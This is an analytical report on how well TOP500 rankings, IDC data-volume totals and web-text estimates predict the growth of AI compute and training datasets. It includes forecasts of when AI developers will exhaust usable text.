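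The match lasted longer for energy efficiency. Performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year in the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and 1.31-fold a year in the most efficient TOP500 machines from 2013 to 2023. Both groups increasingly used the same kinds of chip, and performance per watt doesn't depend on how many chips an owner buys. But the TOP500 efficiency record has risen only about 13% in total since 2023, to 73 billion FLOP/s per watt, so the 1.31-fold rate may no longer apply.

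#### A misleading signal

The November 2026 Top500 list contained only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this to AI data centres taking up new hardware. The organisers likewise see growth moving to "AI factories", according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). If they are right, new entries may fall during an AI boom, and the fall would not mean that demand for computing had slumped. But a single list is weak evidence, because governments replace their supercomputers only every few years. Even if the fall does reflect the AI boom, it came late, since sales of AI chips had already surged in 2023.

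### When total output limits AI

The inventory and the TOP500 tracked AI compute poorly because AI used a small but rising share of the world's computing, or used machines that the series left out. That share cannot rise forever, so chip industry output should track AI compute better as the largest developers take more of it.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's working AI hardware the leading developers used at the end of 2025. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

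| Developers | Share of the world's operational AI compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| These three and the frontier labs at Google and Meta | probably under half |

The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Five American cloud companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at that time, but they rent much of it out, including to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, for example, uses about half of its AI hardware for its cloud business.

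With a share of 20%, OpenAI and Anthropic together could at most increase their share fivefold. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, their combined compute can therefore grow by no more than

2.5⁵ × 5 = 490-fold in five years, or about 3.4-fold a year.

OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, so this limit rules out five more years at the same pace unless the world total grows faster. The total already helps constrain forecasts of five years or more, but not yet forecasts for next year, because the same calculation allows 12.5-fold growth over a single year. If the two companies' share reached 50%, it could only double again, and the five-year limit would fall to 2.9-fold a year.

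The limit may start to matter well before the share approaches 100%, because other customers hold long-term contracts for much of the remaining hardware. The leading developers have to outbid them or wait for new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

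Manufacturers could raise the limit by producing chips faster, but then the cost argument that AI Impacts used against Naik applies again. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, sustaining fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $16 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

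Forecasts of chip production can also test a forecast for a single machine. Pilz and colleagues project that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 2 million chips. Depending on how fast production grows, manufacturers could make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips that year, so the machine would use between 1% and 27% of them. This range is too wide to predict the machine's size, but it shows that chip production would not necessarily prevent the machine from being built.

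The world's total hardware limits a developer's overall compute more tightly than it limits any one training run. Pilz and colleagues find that the largest company-owned supercomputers have consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed, and each company owns or rents many other chips. A developer whose share of the world's hardware has stopped rising could still train a much larger model by taking chips from experiments and customers. Training compute could therefore keep growing for a while after growth in the developer's total compute had slowed.

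## Testing data-volume series against AI training data

Every world total of data is far larger than the datasets that AI developers use. A dataset of ten trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 40 terabytes. IDC counted 64.2 zettabytes of data created or copied in 2020, which is 1.6 billion times as much.

Video accounts for much of the difference. At 2 megabits per second, one second of video takes up 250,000 bytes, while a transcript of one second of speech takes up about 15 bytes. IDC's total also includes repeated copies and viewings, as well as sensor readings and security footage that devices soon delete, so less than 2% of the 2020 data survived into 2021. Some of the surviving data is private, such as emails and company records, so developers can't download it from the web.

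In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much text exists and when AI developers would run out of it. In their 2024 revision, they estimated that the indexed web (the pages search engines list) contains 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2 petabytes.

| Quantity | Size | Multiple of a 10-trillion-token dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Data created or copied in 2020 (IDC) | 64.2 zettabytes | 1.6 billion |
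| The part that survived into 2021 (IDC) | at most 1.3 zettabytes | 32 million |
| Text on the indexed web (Villalobos and colleagues) | 2 petabytes | 51 |
| Dataset of 10 trillion tokens | 40 terabytes | 1 |

IDC's total is 9.2 orders of magnitude larger than the dataset and 7.5 orders of magnitude larger than the text on the web. The text on the web is therefore 1.7 orders of magnitude larger than the dataset. Forecasters need this last figure to estimate how much AI datasets can grow, and IDC's figures give no information about it.

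### Bytes and tokens

Four bytes per token is a good rule for English prose. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), a paper on language-model design, uses 0.24 tokens per byte, or 4.2 bytes per token. Villalobos and colleagues ran GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on several collections and found 4.2 characters per token in books but only 2.5 in computer code and 2.2 in mathematics problems. A terabyte of mathematics problems therefore contains nearly twice as many tokens as a terabyte of books.

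Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. The language model Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, as counted by its own tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers compared. The token counts of two models' datasets can therefore differ by 20% even when the text is the same.

These errors are small compared with the gaps in the table. Conversion becomes a serious problem only when a dataset includes pictures or video. Our World in Data warns in *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) that dataset sizes are comparable only within one type of data, because text datasets may be measured in tokens, image datasets in pictures and video datasets in clips.

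### How much text the web holds

The 2024 revision calculates the text on the indexed web as

stock = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte × growth since the base year.

Google doesn't publish the number of pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from search results. They measured the share of pages in a large web collection that contain a given word, then looked up how many results Google reported for that word. For example, if a word appears on 2% of pages and Google reports 5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with an interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At four bytes per token, a total of 510 trillion tokens implies about 8 kilobytes of text per page, or roughly 1,500 words.

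The interval for the stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, a factor of 16. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count, which relies on Google's programming interface. The interface reports about twice as many results as Google's ordinary search page, an unexplained difference. The language mix is another possible source of error. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, are in English, but another organisation put the English share of the web at 20%. If the lower figure is right, the stock could be up to 2.25 times as large.

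A separate estimate multiplies the number of internet users in each year by the amount of text an average user produces, then adds up the yearly totals. This gives 3,100 trillion tokens, six times the page-based estimate for the indexed web, partly because it includes text on sites that search engines can't read. The method assumes that an average user writes the same amount every year and that nobody deletes anything.

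The 2022 version measured the stock in words and estimated high-quality text separately. It combined five models of the total stock, whose estimates ranged from 96 trillion words for Common Crawl to 146,000 trillion for all recorded speech. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with a 90% interval spanning a factor of 1,000. For high-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues added up books, scientific papers and computer code, and assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a good dataset. This gave 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token.

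### Proxies for the growth of the web

There is no direct record of how fast the web's text grows, so the 2024 revision uses proxies that disagree. Internet traffic was growing 24% a year in 2016, according to Cisco, and Villalobos and colleagues treat this as an upper bound. That is reasonable because traffic is mostly video and can grow without any new text. The number of internet users grows only about 1.8% a year, and Wikipedia's page count grows 2.6%.

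User growth could understate growth in the stock of online text, because users add to that stock every year. In the 2022 version, the model based on internet users had the stock growing 8% a year, so one year's writing equalled about a twelfth of everything previously written online. The stock would keep growing for years even if the number of users stopped rising.

But the web also loses text. Studies of link rot, the gradual disappearance of web pages, mostly find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. If new writing adds 8% and all the pages behind the broken links are gone, the net change ranges from 6% growth to an 8% decline. The true loss is smaller, because some pages only move to a new address.

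A nine-year study by van den Bosch and colleagues found that the size of Google's index fluctuated around a stable average, with no overall growth. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that the web itself stood still. They suggest that link rot may have cancelled out new pages, that Google may keep its index within a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages, or that their methods may miss growth outside Western countries. If Google does limit its index, the series reflects Google's engineering decisions and is useless as a proxy for growth.

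They settled on a range of 0–10% a year, which excludes both the traffic figure and the 27% growth of IDC's datasphere.

### Why the growth rate hardly moves the exhaustion date

A range from no growth to 10% looks too wide for a forecast, but it makes little difference because AI datasets have grown so much faster than the web. The revision fits a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year to dataset sizes. If the web's text grew 20% a year for ten years instead of 10%, the stock would end up larger by a factor of

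(1.20 / 1.10)¹⁰ = 2.4, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude.

Datasets grow by that factor in one year, so ten years of doubled growth would put off exhaustion by about a year.

More generally, if both quantities grow steadily,

years until exhaustion = ln(stock ÷ dataset) ÷ (ln dataset growth factor − ln stock growth factor).

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 revision, estimates the "effective" stock of text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure counts only text good enough for training but allows for repeated use. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one of the largest datasets of 2024. The table shows how long a dataset of that size would take to reach 300 trillion tokens at different growth rates, including IDC's rate of 27%.

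| Dataset growth a year | Stock doesn't grow | Stock grows 10% a year | Stock grows 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold | 2.3 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.4-fold | 3.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 7.4 years | 9.7 years | 18 years |

At 2.4-fold annual growth, a forecaster who wrongly used IDC's rate would misjudge when the stock runs out by about a year. An error in the size of the stock matters more, because a stock ten times as large would last another 2.6 years, and the interval for the effective stock spans a factor of ten.

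This argument is weaker if dataset growth slows to 1.5-fold a year (bottom row), because the choice of proxy then changes the answer from 7 years to 18. Developers may well slow dataset growth as usable text becomes scarce, and the growth rate of the stock would then matter much more.

### How fast datasets have grown

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for language datasets. Villalobos and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 15.8 months, or 1.7-fold growth a year, in the 2022 version of their paper and 2.4-fold growth a year in the 2024 revision. A later Epoch AI page gives 3.7-fold a year.

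The page's table of models helps explain the spread. It starts in 2010, when researchers often trained language models on a million words or fewer, so a trend through all the models is steep. The largest datasets have grown more slowly. The dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3 had 370 billion tokens in May 2020, and the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 had 36 trillion in April 2025, a 97-fold increase, or 2.5-fold a year. But the dataset for Google's 2016 translation system already had 390 billion data points, and growth from there to Qwen3 is only 1.7-fold a year. The growth of the largest datasets since 2020 is the most relevant to when developers will run out of text, and the 2.4-fold rate fits it well.

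One entry would change this picture if it were a true dataset size. The table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, four times as many as Qwen3. It lists 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and the table gives its training compute as 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by six operations per parameter gives

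4.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 5.1 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or 160 trillion tokens.

The entry therefore looks like an estimate calculated backwards from compute. Such an estimate counts repeated text every time the model trains on it, and also counts any text the model generated during reinforcement learning, so it can be much larger than the actual dataset size.

The period from GPT-3 to Qwen3 also allows a direct test of IDC's series. IDC's estimates of data created rose from 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 to 218 in 2025, a factor of 3.4. If GPT-3's dataset had grown by the same factor, it would have reached 1.3 trillion tokens, but Qwen3's dataset was 29 times that size.

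| Series | Yearly growth factor | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 1.0–1.1 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Installed storage | 1.12 | 1.8 |
| Fixed broadband traffic | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| Data created and copied | 1.27 | 3.3 |
| Largest language datasets | 2.4 | 80 |

Training compute is a much better proxy. For a given amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a balance that AI researchers call compute-optimal. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens,

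tokens = √(20 × training compute ÷ 6).

The best dataset size therefore grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold a year, which implies that datasets grow 2.2-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3's dataset, this growth rate predicts 19 trillion tokens in April 2025, about half the actual 36 trillion. The prediction is low because developers have also moved towards smaller models trained on more data, which are cheaper to run.

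The size of the stock of web text had almost no influence on dataset growth between 2020 and 2025. The web's text grew at most 1.6-fold, and the rest of the 97-fold increase in dataset size came from developers using a larger share of it. Qwen3's dataset equals about 7% of the indexed web, compared with less than 0.1% for GPT-3's. That share cannot rise another hundredfold, so the stock should be a better predictor of dataset size over the next few years than it has been.

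### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web's text is menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages. Developers remove most of this before training. The share that remains depends on their methods as well as on what the web contains, and this is the main reason the estimate of usable text changed so much between 2022 and 2024.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from scarce sources such as books and papers. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than such collections. According to Epoch AI, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The estimate rose because more existing text counted as high quality, so the change could not have been predicted from any series of data volumes.

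Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that developers can train a model on the same text several times without much loss of quality. Epoch AI therefore multiplied its estimate of the effective stock by a further two to five, bringing it to 300 trillion tokens. Without this adjustment, the estimate is 60 to 150 trillion unique usable tokens, or 12–29% of the indexed web. Dataset sizes count each token once, so they should be compared with this lower figure. Comparing them with the full 300 trillion makes datasets look two to five times further from the limit than they are.

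Better selection can also reduce the amount of text a developer needs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that Olmo 3, an open model whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing good text, achieved results comparable to those of much larger models on several benchmarks. On the mathematics test in the report, Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 92.7%, a larger gap than "comparable" suggests. But Grok 4 has about 90 times as many parameters, so the gap is not mainly evidence about data.

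#### Permission

Text on the web can be off limits to AI developers. Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages, not to collect theirs, and they can forbid AI training in their terms of use. If a large newspaper blocks AI crawlers, the amount of text available to developers falls, but the volume of text on the web stays the same.

Some owners sell access instead. The New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for AI training in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly discussing similar deals with news organisations. Stanford HAI links these deals to a decline in openly available training data. A licence for one developer does not necessarily give others access, so the usable stock of text now differs between companies.

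#### Machine-written text

A growing part of the web's new text comes from AI models. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In the sample from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The program flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough estimate of its false-positive rate.

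The share was 35% among pages published since the release of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, warns that this figure covers only pages with a detectable date, which are not a random subset of the web. It also notes that Dolezal and colleagues found the same share among newly published websites by a different method. Stanford HAI cites a higher estimate by the firm Graphite, that AI generated just over half of newly published content from January 2025. The estimates are compatible because the 35% also includes pages from 2023 and 2024, when AI wrote less of the web.

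If new pages add 10% to the web's text in a year and AI writes 35% of them, human-written text grows by only 6.5%. A count of pages or bytes would not separate human-written text from AI text. The AI share also varies by type of site. Bestvater and colleagues found AI writing on 9% of .com pages in early 2026 but on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which is no more than the detection program's error rate. Developers who rely on university and government sites for good text have therefore been little affected so far.

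#### Synthetic data

Developers also generate training text on purpose, and they can produce a lot of it. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day, according to an article that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's entire dataset.

In April 2026 Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can replace human writing in pretraining. Mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training five- to tenfold at large scale, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. Models trained purely on synthetic text do well on narrow tasks or at small sizes. The evidence is more favourable for later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason or follow instructions.

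Synthetic data and reused datasets make dataset size harder to interpret. *Motif 3* reports that its model's training data includes synthetic question-and-answer pairs and that about 70% of the data comes from datasets in the Nemotron series. The total therefore doesn't show how much human writing the model was trained on. Forecasters also can't add up the datasets of different models to see how much of the web has been used to train AI, because developers often reuse the same collections.

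### Whether the exhaustion forecast still stands

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that datasets would reach the limit of high-quality text in mid-2024, with an interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens passed their central estimate of that limit, 11 trillion, in April 2024, close to the predicted date. A year later Qwen3 had 36 trillion, well above their upper estimate of 21 trillion. They had predicted the growth of datasets well but set the limit too low.

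The 2024 revision moved the central date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Stanford HAI still cited that interval in April 2026, alongside claims by leading researchers that developers had already used up the supply of good human text.

Qwen3's dataset is 12% of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. If the largest datasets have kept growing 2.4-fold a year since April 2025, they will reach that stock in autumn 2027. At 3.7-fold a year, they would reach it in December 2026. Counting each token only once gives a smaller stock of 60 to 150 trillion usable tokens. On the 2.4-fold trend, the largest dataset would have passed this smaller stock sometime between November 2025 and December 2026, so a developer still on that trend would by now be repeating text or adding other kinds of data.

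Nobody outside the companies can check whether any developer has stayed on the trend. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Most sizes published since Qwen3 are smaller, such as Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens, but they come from developers with less computing power. The forecast still stands mainly because the public evidence so far could not disprove it.

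Extrapolating from compute gives a slightly later date. Epoch AI calculates that the effective stock is enough to train a compute-optimal model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and in 2024 it expected a training run of that size in 2028. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, it would reach that level in early 2029.

The date when developers use up the stock depends more on how many tokens per parameter they train on than on anything a data-volume series measures. If they use five times the compute-optimal number, the dataset for a given amount of compute is √5, or about 2.2, times as large, and the date comes about a year earlier, in 2027. If they use a hundred times the compute-optimal number, the dataset is ten times as large, and Epoch AI finds that they would have used up the stock in 2025. Llama 3 used about eleven times the compute-optimal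 number.

After new text runs out, a developer could still make progress by keeping the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens and making the model larger. In a simple model by Villalobos and colleagues, this gives the same benefit as up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but takes two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They estimate that it could sustain progress for three to six years, at a falling rate.

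### Video, images and private records

Data-volume series include video, images and large private company archives, which estimates of web text leave out. Some of this material could become training data, since language models can learn from video and images as well as text. If text runs short, forecasters have reason to ask how much of this other material exists.

Villalobos and colleagues count an image as about 30 tokens. They chose this as a midpoint between an estimate that an image holds at least three tokens' worth of information and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use. People take perhaps 2 trillion pictures a year, so ten years of pictures would come to about 600 trillion tokens, similar in size to the indexed web.

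For video, they treat each second as one image. Users upload about a trillion seconds a year to YouTube, and the revision gives the total for ten years as 100 trillion tokens. That is a slip, since

10¹² seconds × 30 tokens × 10 years = 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion tokens.

They then estimate all online video at about 1,000 trillion tokens by dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. With the correct figure, the estimate would be about 4,300 trillion. By their own assumptions, that is more than eight times the size of the web's text. They conclude that video would not change their results much because they treat the two as similar in size.

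The figure of 30 tokens per second could easily be wrong by more than that. If nearly all the useful information in a video is in the speech, a second is worth no more than 4 or 5 tokens, and the total falls to about 640 trillion. If a model can learn several hundred tokens' worth from each image, which is how many encoders use, the total is in the tens of thousands of trillions. Counting video bytes can't settle this, because a sharper picture takes more bytes but might add nothing a model could use.

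Private text is also plentiful. Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. The revision multiplies this by 0.8 to get 4.5 tokens, but a token is about 0.8 words, so it should have divided, which gives 7.1 tokens. This correction raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion. Emails could add 625 trillion tokens a year, assuming one in ten is unique and has 50 words. Together, a year of messages and emails would contain more text than the entire indexed web.

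For closed platforms such as Facebook, Villalobos and colleagues used traffic as a proxy for text. They estimated how many tokens each of four platforms holds and divided that by the platform's share of web traffic to get a total for the whole web. If text were proportional to traffic, all four totals would match. Facebook gave 3,000 trillion tokens and Reddit 140 trillion, with Twitter and Instagram in between. The average the researchers used was 760 trillion, which they described as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The highest estimate is 21 times the lowest, so traffic tracks text only loosely, even among sites where people mostly post and comment.

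This data can add to the supply of training data only if somebody keeps it, and most security footage is not kept. Developers also need legal access. They are unlikely to get it for private messages at scale, because the law protects the messages and rival companies hold them on separate platforms. The 2022 version includes a guess that a single rich company such as Google could obtain about 100 trillion words, all the big technology companies together ten times as many, and humanity as a whole a hundred times as many. Reaching the last figure would require a worldwide effort over several years to record text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

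The data must also contain information that a model cannot learn more easily from text. Astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes a year, which at four bytes per token would be about a thousand times the stock of web text. But these data are noisy and highly repetitive, and it is unclear how much they would help a language model.

Even a large reserve would delay exhaustion by only a few years at recent growth rates. Adding 4,300 trillion tokens of video to the 510 trillion on the indexed web makes the stock 9.4 times as large, but growth of 2.4 times a year would use up the increase in 2.6 years. To delay exhaustion for much longer, developers would need to use the kind of data volume that IDC counts. One zettabyte of video at 2 megabits per second runs for 4 × 10¹⁵ seconds, which is 120,000 trillion tokens at 30 tokens a second. If none of it were duplicated and all of it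 were available and useful, it would be about 235 times the text on the indexed web.

A forecaster tracking that reserve would need a series that separates stored data from deleted data, originals from copies, and text from images and video. Villalobos and colleagues looked for such a breakdown and found that recent reports combine all types of data into one total in bytes.
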